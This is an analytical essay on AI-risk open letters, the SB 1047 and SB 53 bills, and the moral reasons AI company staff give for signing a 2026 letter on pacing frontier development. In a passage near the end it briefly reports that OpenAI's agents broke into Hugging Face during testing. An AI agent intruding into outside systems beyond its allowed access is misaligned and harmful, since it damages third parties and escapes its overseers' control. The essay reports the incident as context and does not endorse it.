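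The institute was also easy to criticize. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the institute's largest listed donor, the Musk Foundation, gave it about $4.2 million in 2021, and that Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms. Several signatures were fake, including those of Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began verifying each new signer. An engineer who saw LeCun's name on the first day and his denial on the second had good reason to distrust the list, whatever they thought of the letter's argument.

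Competition is enough to explain why the labs did not pause. Almost none of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had expected a pause, and several sympathized with companies that could not realistically stop alone. The Future of Life Institute's following did not shrink. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures on the pause letter and 134,015 on a 2025 statement that goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Most signers are presumably not engineers, though, and the totals may reflect publicity as much as opinion.

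### One sentence about extinction

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the center kept it short so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely risks or the best solutions could all sign (KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*).

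The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers of the AI extinction statement. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Many senior technical people also signed, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman of OpenAI and David Silver of Google DeepMind. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

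The pause letter is a useful comparison because the two texts came out so close together. The later text was blunter about extinction and didn't mention misinformation or lost jobs, yet it did better among the people who build the most powerful systems. This suggests that talk of extinction wasn't what put engineers off the pause letter. The most obvious reason the later text did better is that it didn't ask them to do anything specific, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

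The policy request may not explain the whole difference, because a different organization ran the second campaign. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and some people probably signed because they admired others who had.

Those names also invited criticism. Many critics of the pause letter had complained about Musk. The people now warning of extinction included executives who were building the technology, and critics could say that the warning made their products sound powerful. In an essay for Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote of the "end-of-days hype" around AI companies and said the real threats were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. *Nature*'s editors called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" in an editorial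 that *Big bang, low bar* criticizes.

The center had anticipated some of this. Its staff wrote in the press release that it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing people, but the widely quoted sentence did not mention them.

Some people in AI ethics saw no conflict. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, published a statement with more than 250 signers, including some from Google and Google DeepMind. The signers welcomed the growing calls for AI that protects "public interests and fundamental rights" and pointed to existing research on biased algorithms that deny people lifesaving care. They did not mention extinction or attack anyone who had. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, signed both the FAccT statement and the extinction statement. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, signed the FAccT statement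 and the pause letter, although he thought the letter's request and reasons were wrong.

The extinction statement's wording provoked opposition, but mostly from people who had already rejected the pause letter or its kind of argument. No one has measured a fall in engineers' support, and several of the most prominent engineers in the field signed the statement.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

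The critics mainly argued that extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI is already causing. For example, individuals might worry less about bias or misinformation after reading about extinction, or institutions might move money, staff and regulation toward the more dramatic risk.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the first possibility in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction to the article. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers took the headlines from real articles and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

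Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Values in the last column are corrected for the study's many comparisons, and those below 0.05 are statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
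|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

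If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers for those harms should be negative, but only one of the six is. That one just misses statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. However, the third study recruited only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British, so the results don't entirely rule out an effect in Britain. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

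This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines use up the public's capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about engineers, because participants gave their ratings once, soon after reading, and had no budget or working week to divide up. An evaluation team with time for one more test has to choose between testing for bias and testing for loss of control, even if everyone on it cares about both.

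*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also leave the institutional version of the claim open. Funders and regulators might still shift their attention, and no survey of individual worries would detect it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps and questions each one. For instance, critics say that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, but the paper suggests that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused the talk. Even if the talk did attract investment, someone would still have to show that the money came at the expense of work on present harms.

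There is little sign that existential risk has pushed out researchers' other concerns. In the University College London survey, published three years after both campaigns, few researchers named it as their greatest worry, though that doesn't prove the campaigns had no effect on priorities. Whether or not the warnings distract people, a campaigner can still lose an engineer who believes they do, and a study of the American public may not change that engineer's mind.

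### FTX, OpenAI's board and effective altruism

Critics of the pause letter also attacked the philosophy behind it. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organization, and Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts shared this concern. Longtermism has close ties to effective altruism, whose reputation had just suffered badly.

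In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed when it could not return its customers' deposits. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his foundation's Future Fund had paid for work on AI safety. A year later, a jury convicted him of fraud. His former colleague Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty, testified that he considered himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit that view.

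The FTX case made reasoning from outcomes look very bad. It resembles the example of the thief who sells a stolen laptop and gives the money to charity, except that Bankman-Fried also spent money on luxury property and risky trades. It also fits the trust experiments, in which people were wary of anyone who would harm an innocent person for the greater good. After FTX, an engineer who disliked an expected-harm calculation could point to a famous example of where such calculations might lead.

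Bankman-Fried's fraud might reasonably make someone doubt a longtermist organization's honesty, and therefore its estimates, which an engineer often has to take on trust. But the fraud gives no reason to doubt a test result that the engineer can reproduce, and it is not evidence about whether an AI system can escape control.

Two weeks after the conviction, on November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors responsible had ties to effective altruism, and many people assumed that the dispute was about AI risk. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. In their letter, they said the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".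 Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his removal.

This is the clearest case of engineers turning on people associated with AI risk. If the employees' account is right, they also reacted strongly against outcome-based reasoning, since the directors seemed ready to sacrifice the company and everyone's job to a larger goal. But the directors had not publicly argued about risk, and Emmett Shear, whom they chose as interim chief executive, said they had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The employees also had other reasons to object, including loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues and a planned sale of their shares that the crisis put in doubt.

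Sutskever's behavior shows that concern about AI risk can be separate from support for Altman's removal. He signed the extinction statement in May, voted to remove Altman in November, and signed the employees' letter asking for Altman's return a few days later, though nothing suggests that he had changed his mind about AI risk between the vote and the letter.

No published survey seems to have asked engineers about effective altruism before and after either event. The AI Impacts surveys come closest. Researchers answered one in the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed, and the next in October 2023, after the collapse and both open letters. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority was 69 percent in the first and 70 percent in the second, about the same as in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 percent in both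 AI Impacts surveys.

These figures suggest that concern didn't fall sharply, but a modest fall is possible. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have raised concern enough to offset any drop caused by the scandals. The respondents were also conference authors rather than company staff, and they all answered before the OpenAI crisis.

Less than a year after the crisis, about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies backed a California bill on catastrophic risk, and in July 2026 AI company employees signed their own letter about the pace of AI development. These actions are some evidence that effective altruism could have lost a great deal of credibility among engineers without the argument about risk losing much.

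### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered AI models that cost at least $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and expensive modifications of such models (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut down models they directly controlled, and the state could have taken legal action against them if their models caused serious harm or threatened public safety (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). The bill would also have protected employees who reported risks.

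Supporters mostly argued from expected harm, but they cited disasters smaller and more concrete than extinction, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that an "AI-terminator" would wake up and kill everyone. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it did not require a license.

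The fight was bitter all the same. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Opponents accused supporters of fearmongering, but most of their detailed objections were about what the bill would do:

- **Legal costs.** The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that startups would have to hire lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".
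- **Liability for other people's actions.** Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the original developer could be responsible when somebody else misused a model, and that no developer can predict every use.
- **Open models.** The venture capital firm a16z wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't check what people later do with it, so legal responsibility for misuse would make publishing riskier.
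- **Academic research.** Li also worried that companies would stop releasing the open models that university researchers depend on.

Ng's complaint is partly about facts, since a person who thinks a risk is hypothetical will resent the burden of preventing it. The other complaints would matter even to someone who took the risk of catastrophe seriously. An engineer might think AI could help terrorists make a weapon and still believe that liability for modified models would leave the technology in the hands of a few large companies.

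Some of these objections had answers. By the time the bill passed, the shutdown rule applied only to models that a developer directly controlled, so a company did not have to switch off copies that others had downloaded. The liability problem was harder to fix, because anyone could cheaply modify an open model and leave its original developer responsible.

Many engineers supported the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement in favor. At least 37 of the early signers worked for companies that opposed the bill. The signers warned that powerful models might soon pose "severe risks", which is an argument from outcomes. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for those risks, which sounds more like a professional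 standard.

Others argued from what they had seen at work. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), former employees wrote that they had joined the company to make its systems safe, and that OpenAI and its rivals might create systems capable of critical harm. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The Markup (2024) that he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave some users early access to an OpenAI model. He believed the bill would have prevented it or led an employee to report it promptly. An engineer can accept this kind of argument without having a view about extinction.

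The only poll with separate figures for technical workers came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation. In July 2024, it asked 1,000 California voters about the bill in a question that mentioned "catastrophic harm". Sixty-four percent of tech workers supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it, compared with 58 and 20 percent of other voters, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.

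The tech figures are rough. AIPI (2024) does not give the size of the group, but the averages in its detailed results imply that it had between 70 and 150 people. Only 46 percent of them wanted their legislators to vote for the bill, even though 64 percent wanted the governor to sign it if it passed. Working in tech could also include jobs outside engineering, such as selling phones. Still, a small sample can't easily explain a lead of 47 points, so the poll shows no sign that catastrophic language turned tech workers in general against the bill.

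A second poll, in September, gives more evidence about speakers. AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI, and put them to 1,018 likely voters. AIPI published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| What voters considered | For the bill | Against the bill | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description with brief arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
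| Which side's arguments they agreed with more | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Which side they took after learning who was on it | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

Supporters had their largest lead on the first question, which already mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their lead was smallest when voters learned that Musk, Hinton and a large labor union were on one side, and Nancy Pelosi, many startups and numerous academic organizations were on the other. This wasn't an experiment, since the three questions also differ in other ways, and the respondents were ordinary voters rather than engineers. But the results suggest that the messengers hurt the supporters more than their warnings did.

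The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He was disputing the policy while accepting that AI can be dangerous. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" (California State Senate). A year later, most of the 1,601 California adults surveyed by Carnegie California (2025) still thought that safety should come before innovation.

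Two later changes help separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the frame. Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024 but kept its focus on catastrophe. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, the legislature passed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which also addressed catastrophic risk and used the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it left out the shutdown rule and the liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it.

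Models became more capable and new political pressures arose in the year between the two bills, so the milder requirements may not fully explain the second bill's success. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the first bill is also somewhat doubtful, since the law he signed concentrates on the largest models too. But Wiener's warning about catastrophe had hardly changed, and this time it did not stop a leading AI company from supporting the bill or Newsom from signing it.

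## The Pacing the Frontier letter and its signers' reasons

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development in case the world ever needs them. By the end of the day, 70 signers had added public comments, which offer some evidence of their reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI most of the credit for organizing the letter.

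### What the signers agreed to

The letter is seven sentences long. It opens with the hope that AI could bring "a dramatically better future", though this is "not guaranteed". This is a mild argument from outcomes because it leaves open what would happen instead, which signers might imagine as anything from a disappointing decade to human extinction.

The letter's next two sentences make factual claims. One is that the top labs think AI may soon be able to do AI research itself. The signers aren't sure how much faster progress would then become, but they see "a real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. This is the most alarming part of the letter, but an engineer can accept it without accepting the whole argument for existential risk. The signers don't claim that AI would resist being shut off or that ordinary testing would miss the problem.

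In its fourth sentence, Pacing the Frontier says that society "may need the option to buy time" for better security, closer supervision of AI and work on "emerging risks". "May" and "option" both weaken the claim, so a signer agrees only that the ability to slow down could be useful.

In the fifth and sixth sentences, the signers explain why no company has already dealt with this. Each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. The engineer in the release example sees no point in waiting if a rival won't. The signers accept this reasoning and ask for a way to make the rival wait too.

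The signers end by asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The effort would build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". They don't name the tools or say when anyone should use them. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, suspects that the signers want a treaty that both the United States and China would have reason to sign, talks with China, and technology to check that each side keeps its word. His reading is reasonable, but someone who wanted only a research program could also have signed the letter.

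The letter never mentions extinction. It doesn't mention rights, public consent or the duties of engineers either.

### "Pace" instead of "pause"

The signers of the 2023 pause letter wanted AI labs to immediately stop training their largest models, whereas the 2026 signers asked for no change in anyone's current plans. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the 2026 signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

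The safety researcher Daniel Eth explained the difference between pausing and pacing by comparing AI to a car. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. Dean Ball, who helped write the second poll on SB 1047 and now works at OpenAI, signed the letter with a similar idea in mind. He wants any slowdown to be temporary and expects progress during it to be much faster than it is today (Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

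Other signers would go much further. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, supported the effort but thought people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing means. The letter is therefore an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people endorse the same step for different reasons. Some signers also disagree about what should come next.

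The distinction between preparing to slow AI development and actually slowing it was easy to miss. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development.

### Who signed

On the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. The first two columns below come from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's website that a GitHub user saved that day. The last column comes from Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. He counted slightly later, when there were a few more signers.

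| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | Estimated share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

By Trask's figures, 1,095 of the 26,259 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, or about 4 percent. The employee total is unreliable because it comes from LinkedIn, which counts anyone who lists a company as their employer. That can include people who have left and miss people without a profile. The Google figure, 10,219, must cover little more than Google DeepMind, since Google as a whole employs far more people. But the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, so the 1.9 percent signing rate listed for Google is too high for either DeepMind or the whole company.

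The 4 percent is also a share of all staff, not just engineers. LinkedIn's totals include sales and office staff, and the signers include recruiters, account executives and a lawyer. If half of Anthropic's listed employees are technical, and nine in ten of its signers are, then about 18 percent of its technical staff signed. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

The other 96 percent did not necessarily disagree. Some may not have seen the letter by July 28, and some people never sign open letters. The number of signers had risen to 1,324 by August 2, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). By then they included Ilya Sutskever, who had also signed the extinction statement in 2023. The share was clearly higher than 4 percent among better-known staff. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed.

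### The reasons in 70 comments

The comments are the closest thing we have to a record of the moral reasons AI company staff give when they choose the reasons themselves. The comments can be sorted by a fairly simple rule.

A signer's comment counts as outcome-based if the signer mentions something good or bad that AI could cause, or calls AI risky or dangerous. It counts as an appeal to rights or democratic consent if the signer mentions liberty, privacy or another right, wants the public or its representatives to have a say, or objects to too much power in private or government hands. It counts as an appeal to professional prudence if the signer calls for responsible work, safety research, or testing, understanding or planning before going ahead. A comment that fits more than one category is mixed. Requests for time, coordination, regulation or the option to slow down don't count, because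 the letter already covers most of these. Remarks that AI is moving fast or that society isn't ready don't count either.

| Reason given | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 22 | "Seat belts and speed limits save lives" |
| Rights or democratic consent only | 2 | AI must not "be shaped solely by the demands of capital markets" |
| Professional prudence only | 7 | "Let's work together to build this technology safely and responsibly!" |
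| Mixed | 25 | "Developing technology shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival." |
| None of these | 14 | "I'm personally quite scared of the pace of progress." |

Including the mixed comments, 46 of the 70 comments cite outcomes, 26 cite professional prudence and 10 cite rights or democratic consent. Seventeen of the 25 mixed comments combine outcomes with prudence. For example, Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote that AI could go very badly for humanity, and that people can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Parnas made much the same complaint about missile-defense software.

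The ten comments that mention rights or democracy are mostly about who should decide. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes to set the pace of AI progress, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that a badly designed slowdown would let "one actor own the future". Nobody argued that the public hadn't consented to the risk.

Some signers were blunter than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and an anonymous Google employee wanted a world in which their children are not "wiped out". But many more signers wrote about cyberattacks, misuse or loss of control, or left the danger vague.

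More than half of the comments mention the race between companies or countries, or the need to act together. This is the most common theme, but it isn't a moral reason. A signer who mentions it may believe that slowing down would save lives, respect the public's rights or be good engineering, and readers often can't tell which from the comment.

These counts are rough, because many comments are only a sentence or two long and a second reader might easily put ten of them in different categories. Laura Weidinger of Google, for instance, objected to a race "without assurances on governance, safety or the technology serving the public interest", which counts here as outcomes plus prudence but could also be an appeal to public authority. Reclassifying ten comments would not close the gap between outcomes and rights. But some of that gap may come from the letter itself, because people who have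 just read about "a real risk" are likely to use the word "risk" when they explain why they signed.

The 70 commenters may also differ from the other signers. They make up only 6 percent of the total, and Meta staff wrote 14 of the comments despite being a small part of the list. Almost a quarter of Meta's signers commented, compared with 4 percent of Anthropic's. Perhaps people whose company had not backed the letter felt more need to explain themselves. All but five commenters gave their names, so they knew their managers could read what they wrote.

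### Whether the wording hides the danger

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, went through the letter clause by clause and found it too soft. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and had endorsed the letter, reproduces the criticism and answers it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

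Soares objected most strongly to the hopeful opening. He thinks experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If experts disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. It would look bad if its engineers began a joint statement by promising "dramatically better commutes".

He had similar complaints about other phrases. "To realize AI's potential" implies the potential is good, though AI could also kill everyone. "Emerging risks" could either mean models that break into other companies' computers or mean machines that replace humanity, and he suspected readers would think of the first while signers meant the second. He also doubted that security measures could hold an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option "to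 stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

This is largely an argument from professional duty. Soares wrote that engineers in any mature field with lives at stake would consider such a response "laughably negligent". Like Parnas, he thinks people who know about a danger have a duty to describe it plainly to the public.

The bridge comparison makes a strong case for candor but is a weaker guide to what the engineers should do. An unsafe bridge has an owner or a public authority that can close it, so its engineers only need to report the fault. No international body can currently close an AI project, and the signers were asking for help to create something like one. Even so, a franker letter could have made the same request.

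Mowshowitz was sad about the opening sentence, would have preferred "potential upside" to "potential", and agreed with Soares's version of the central clause. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers. He believed that making the letter any more explicit would have reduced the number of signers, and that attracting more would have required vaguer wording. He called the phrase about emerging risks "maximally ambiguous on purpose".

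Several comments support him. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme". Danny Sawyer of Google thought a rushed attempt could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted people to plan it properly. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, described his signature as "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". The four would probably not all have signed a letter about stopping.

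Drake Thomas of Anthropic, at the other extreme, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at very roughly 40 percent. He would rather have talked about avoiding mass death than about realizing AI's potential, but he still thought the letter was close to the best that such a broad group could have agreed on.

These reactions are better evidence about the word "stop" than about "extinction". The 2023 extinction statement had already shown that the word "extinction" alone doesn't deter senior people from signing, but it contained no specific request. Nobody has tested whether AI company staff would sign a statement that names extinction and also asks for a policy.

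### Why so many people signed

The most dramatic explanation is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, a week before the letter came out. Nolan reports that the incident appears to have caused widespread alarm at the labs. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, and that delay probably worried people who work on monitoring.

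The break-in doesn't explain where the idea came from. Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause on June 4. The following week, OpenAI proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The organizers had 1,134 signatures on the day they published, so they must have begun collecting them earlier, though it isn't clear whether they began before July 21. Only one of the 70 commenters named the incident: Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, who called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Others may have had it in mind, so the break-in could still have persuaded many people who were hesitating.

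Faster progress fits the signers' comments better. At least a dozen mentioned it, often drawing on their own work. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating what AI can do at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models do more of that work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote his own code a year ago and no longer does. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder to find.

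These signers had seen one of the letter's factual claims, that AI is beginning to automate AI research, start to come true in their own work, so they didn't need a new moral argument. An engineer who thought the whole subject was remote in 2022 could have signed in 2026 without changing their ethics.

Senior signers probably helped as well, because an employee who sees the company's chief scientist on a list has less reason to fear that signing will hurt their career. But the name of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was missing when Astral Codex Ten first looked at the published letter and appeared later, so his signature can't have persuaded the people who had already signed. Astral Codex Ten suggests that he may have waited to avoid pressuring his staff.

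The effect of company support is harder to separate from other influences. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and they had the highest estimated shares of signers. Meta declined to comment, and on the day of publication Mark Zuckerberg complained that the discourse of rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). But 62 Meta employees signed anyway, including the company's chief scientist. Endorsement also didn't guarantee a high turnout, since Anthropic's estimated share was three times OpenAI's. Anthropic may simply have hired more people who were already worried.

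The public endorsements came after the letter was out, so they can't explain the first signatures, but private support might. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who knew this would have seen little danger in signing. Still, 267 people chose to be anonymous, so not everyone felt safe.

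Each signature can also make signing seem more worthwhile to others. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at every lab can see that the others also want to slow down.

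The organizers of the February letter on military AI had used the same idea, writing that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios). That letter was about fixed limits rather than loss of control, but it also attracted nearly a thousand signers, from only two companies. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups collected names in different ways and over different periods, but they don't suggest that AI company staff will sign only one kind of moral argument.

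### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected that the biggest companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down (The Next Web).

Catalini asks whether the plan would work, a question the signers had partly answered by asking for an international effort. Sinofsky questions the signers' sincerity. They reply that one company can't achieve much by stopping, because its staff, money and computing power would go to its rivals. Astral Codex Ten guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 percent.

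Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, doesn't accept that reply. He thinks the danger is now so great that nobody at a leading lab should be making AI more capable, and he argues that one person or company stopping would make it easier for others to stop. If Irving is right, competitive pressure excuses the signers less than the letter suggests.

The suspicion about smaller competitors is hard to prove or rule out. It has some basis, since OpenAI helped write a letter about rules that could affect its rivals. Astral Codex Ten put the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the whole campaign at perhaps 30 percent. But OpenAI also signed an industry letter that summer defending open models, which help smaller companies compete. Altman said the industry had to find a way to pace AI without appearing to capture its regulators or collude, according to the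 Chinese news report *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

Employees may not share their company's motives. Many own shares, whose value could fall in a real slowdown or rise if rules held back competitors. Self-interest therefore doesn't clearly predict whether an employee would sign, but it helps explain why a request with no immediate downside was easy to support.

OpenAI's later actions give some support to both sides. The company paused parts of its frontier development because of the Hugging Face incident, which shows that a lab can stop some work voluntarily if an incident is alarming enough. It then released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Around the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the letter, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs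 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

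## How people with different moral reasons stay in one coalition

Micah Carroll and Dylan Moore both work at OpenAI. Carroll could imagine an indefinite ban on AI development, while Moore wanted America to keep its lead. Both could sign *Pacing the Frontier* because it left open whether to ban development. Leaving a question open can bring many people into a coalition, but the coalition may split when it has to decide.

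### Agreeing on a rule but not the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) named this arrangement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, which explains how judges with different philosophies decide cases together. When they disagree about an abstract principle, they leave it unsettled and agree on more specific things, the result and a fairly narrow reason for it. Suppose police arrest a woman for holding a sign outside city hall. One judge wants to protect her speech because open debate leads to better government, and another because she has a right to speak regardless of the results. Both can agree to release her and rule that police may not arrest people for peaceful protest.

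Conversely, people can agree on a broad phrase while disputing what it requires. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, warns that such agreements can hide wide disagreement about particular cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreement on phrases such as "freedom of speech" helps people write a constitution, while agreement on particular practices helps them live under it. In AI policy, "companies should develop AI responsibly" is a broad phrase, whereas requiring companies to report a specified list of failures is a particular practice.

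Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage by the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who thought happiness was too complex to pursue except through "secondary ends". People with different ultimate standards often agree on these ends, so even someone who thinks only outcomes matter can have good reason to work with people who don't.

### Three engineers and a reporting rule

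Suppose a government proposes that AI companies tell a public agency within three days whenever a model escapes their control or harms someone, and that the agency publish the reports. Three engineers support the rule for different reasons, and none of them has to persuade the others. Alice, who reasons from outcomes, expects other companies to fix the same fault before it does more damage. Bob thinks people have a right to know what an AI system has done to them. Carol thinks competent engineers report failures so that others can learn from them.

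Then the company complains that reporting would slow its releases. It expects 200 incidents a year, and each report would delay releases by half a day, for a total of 100 days. It offers to report only the ten or so incidents that cause more than $1 million in damage, which would reduce the delay to five days. Alice estimates that those ten reports would prevent nine-tenths of the harm that all 200 would. She accepts the offer because she thinks avoiding 95 days of delay would do more good than preventing the remaining tenth.

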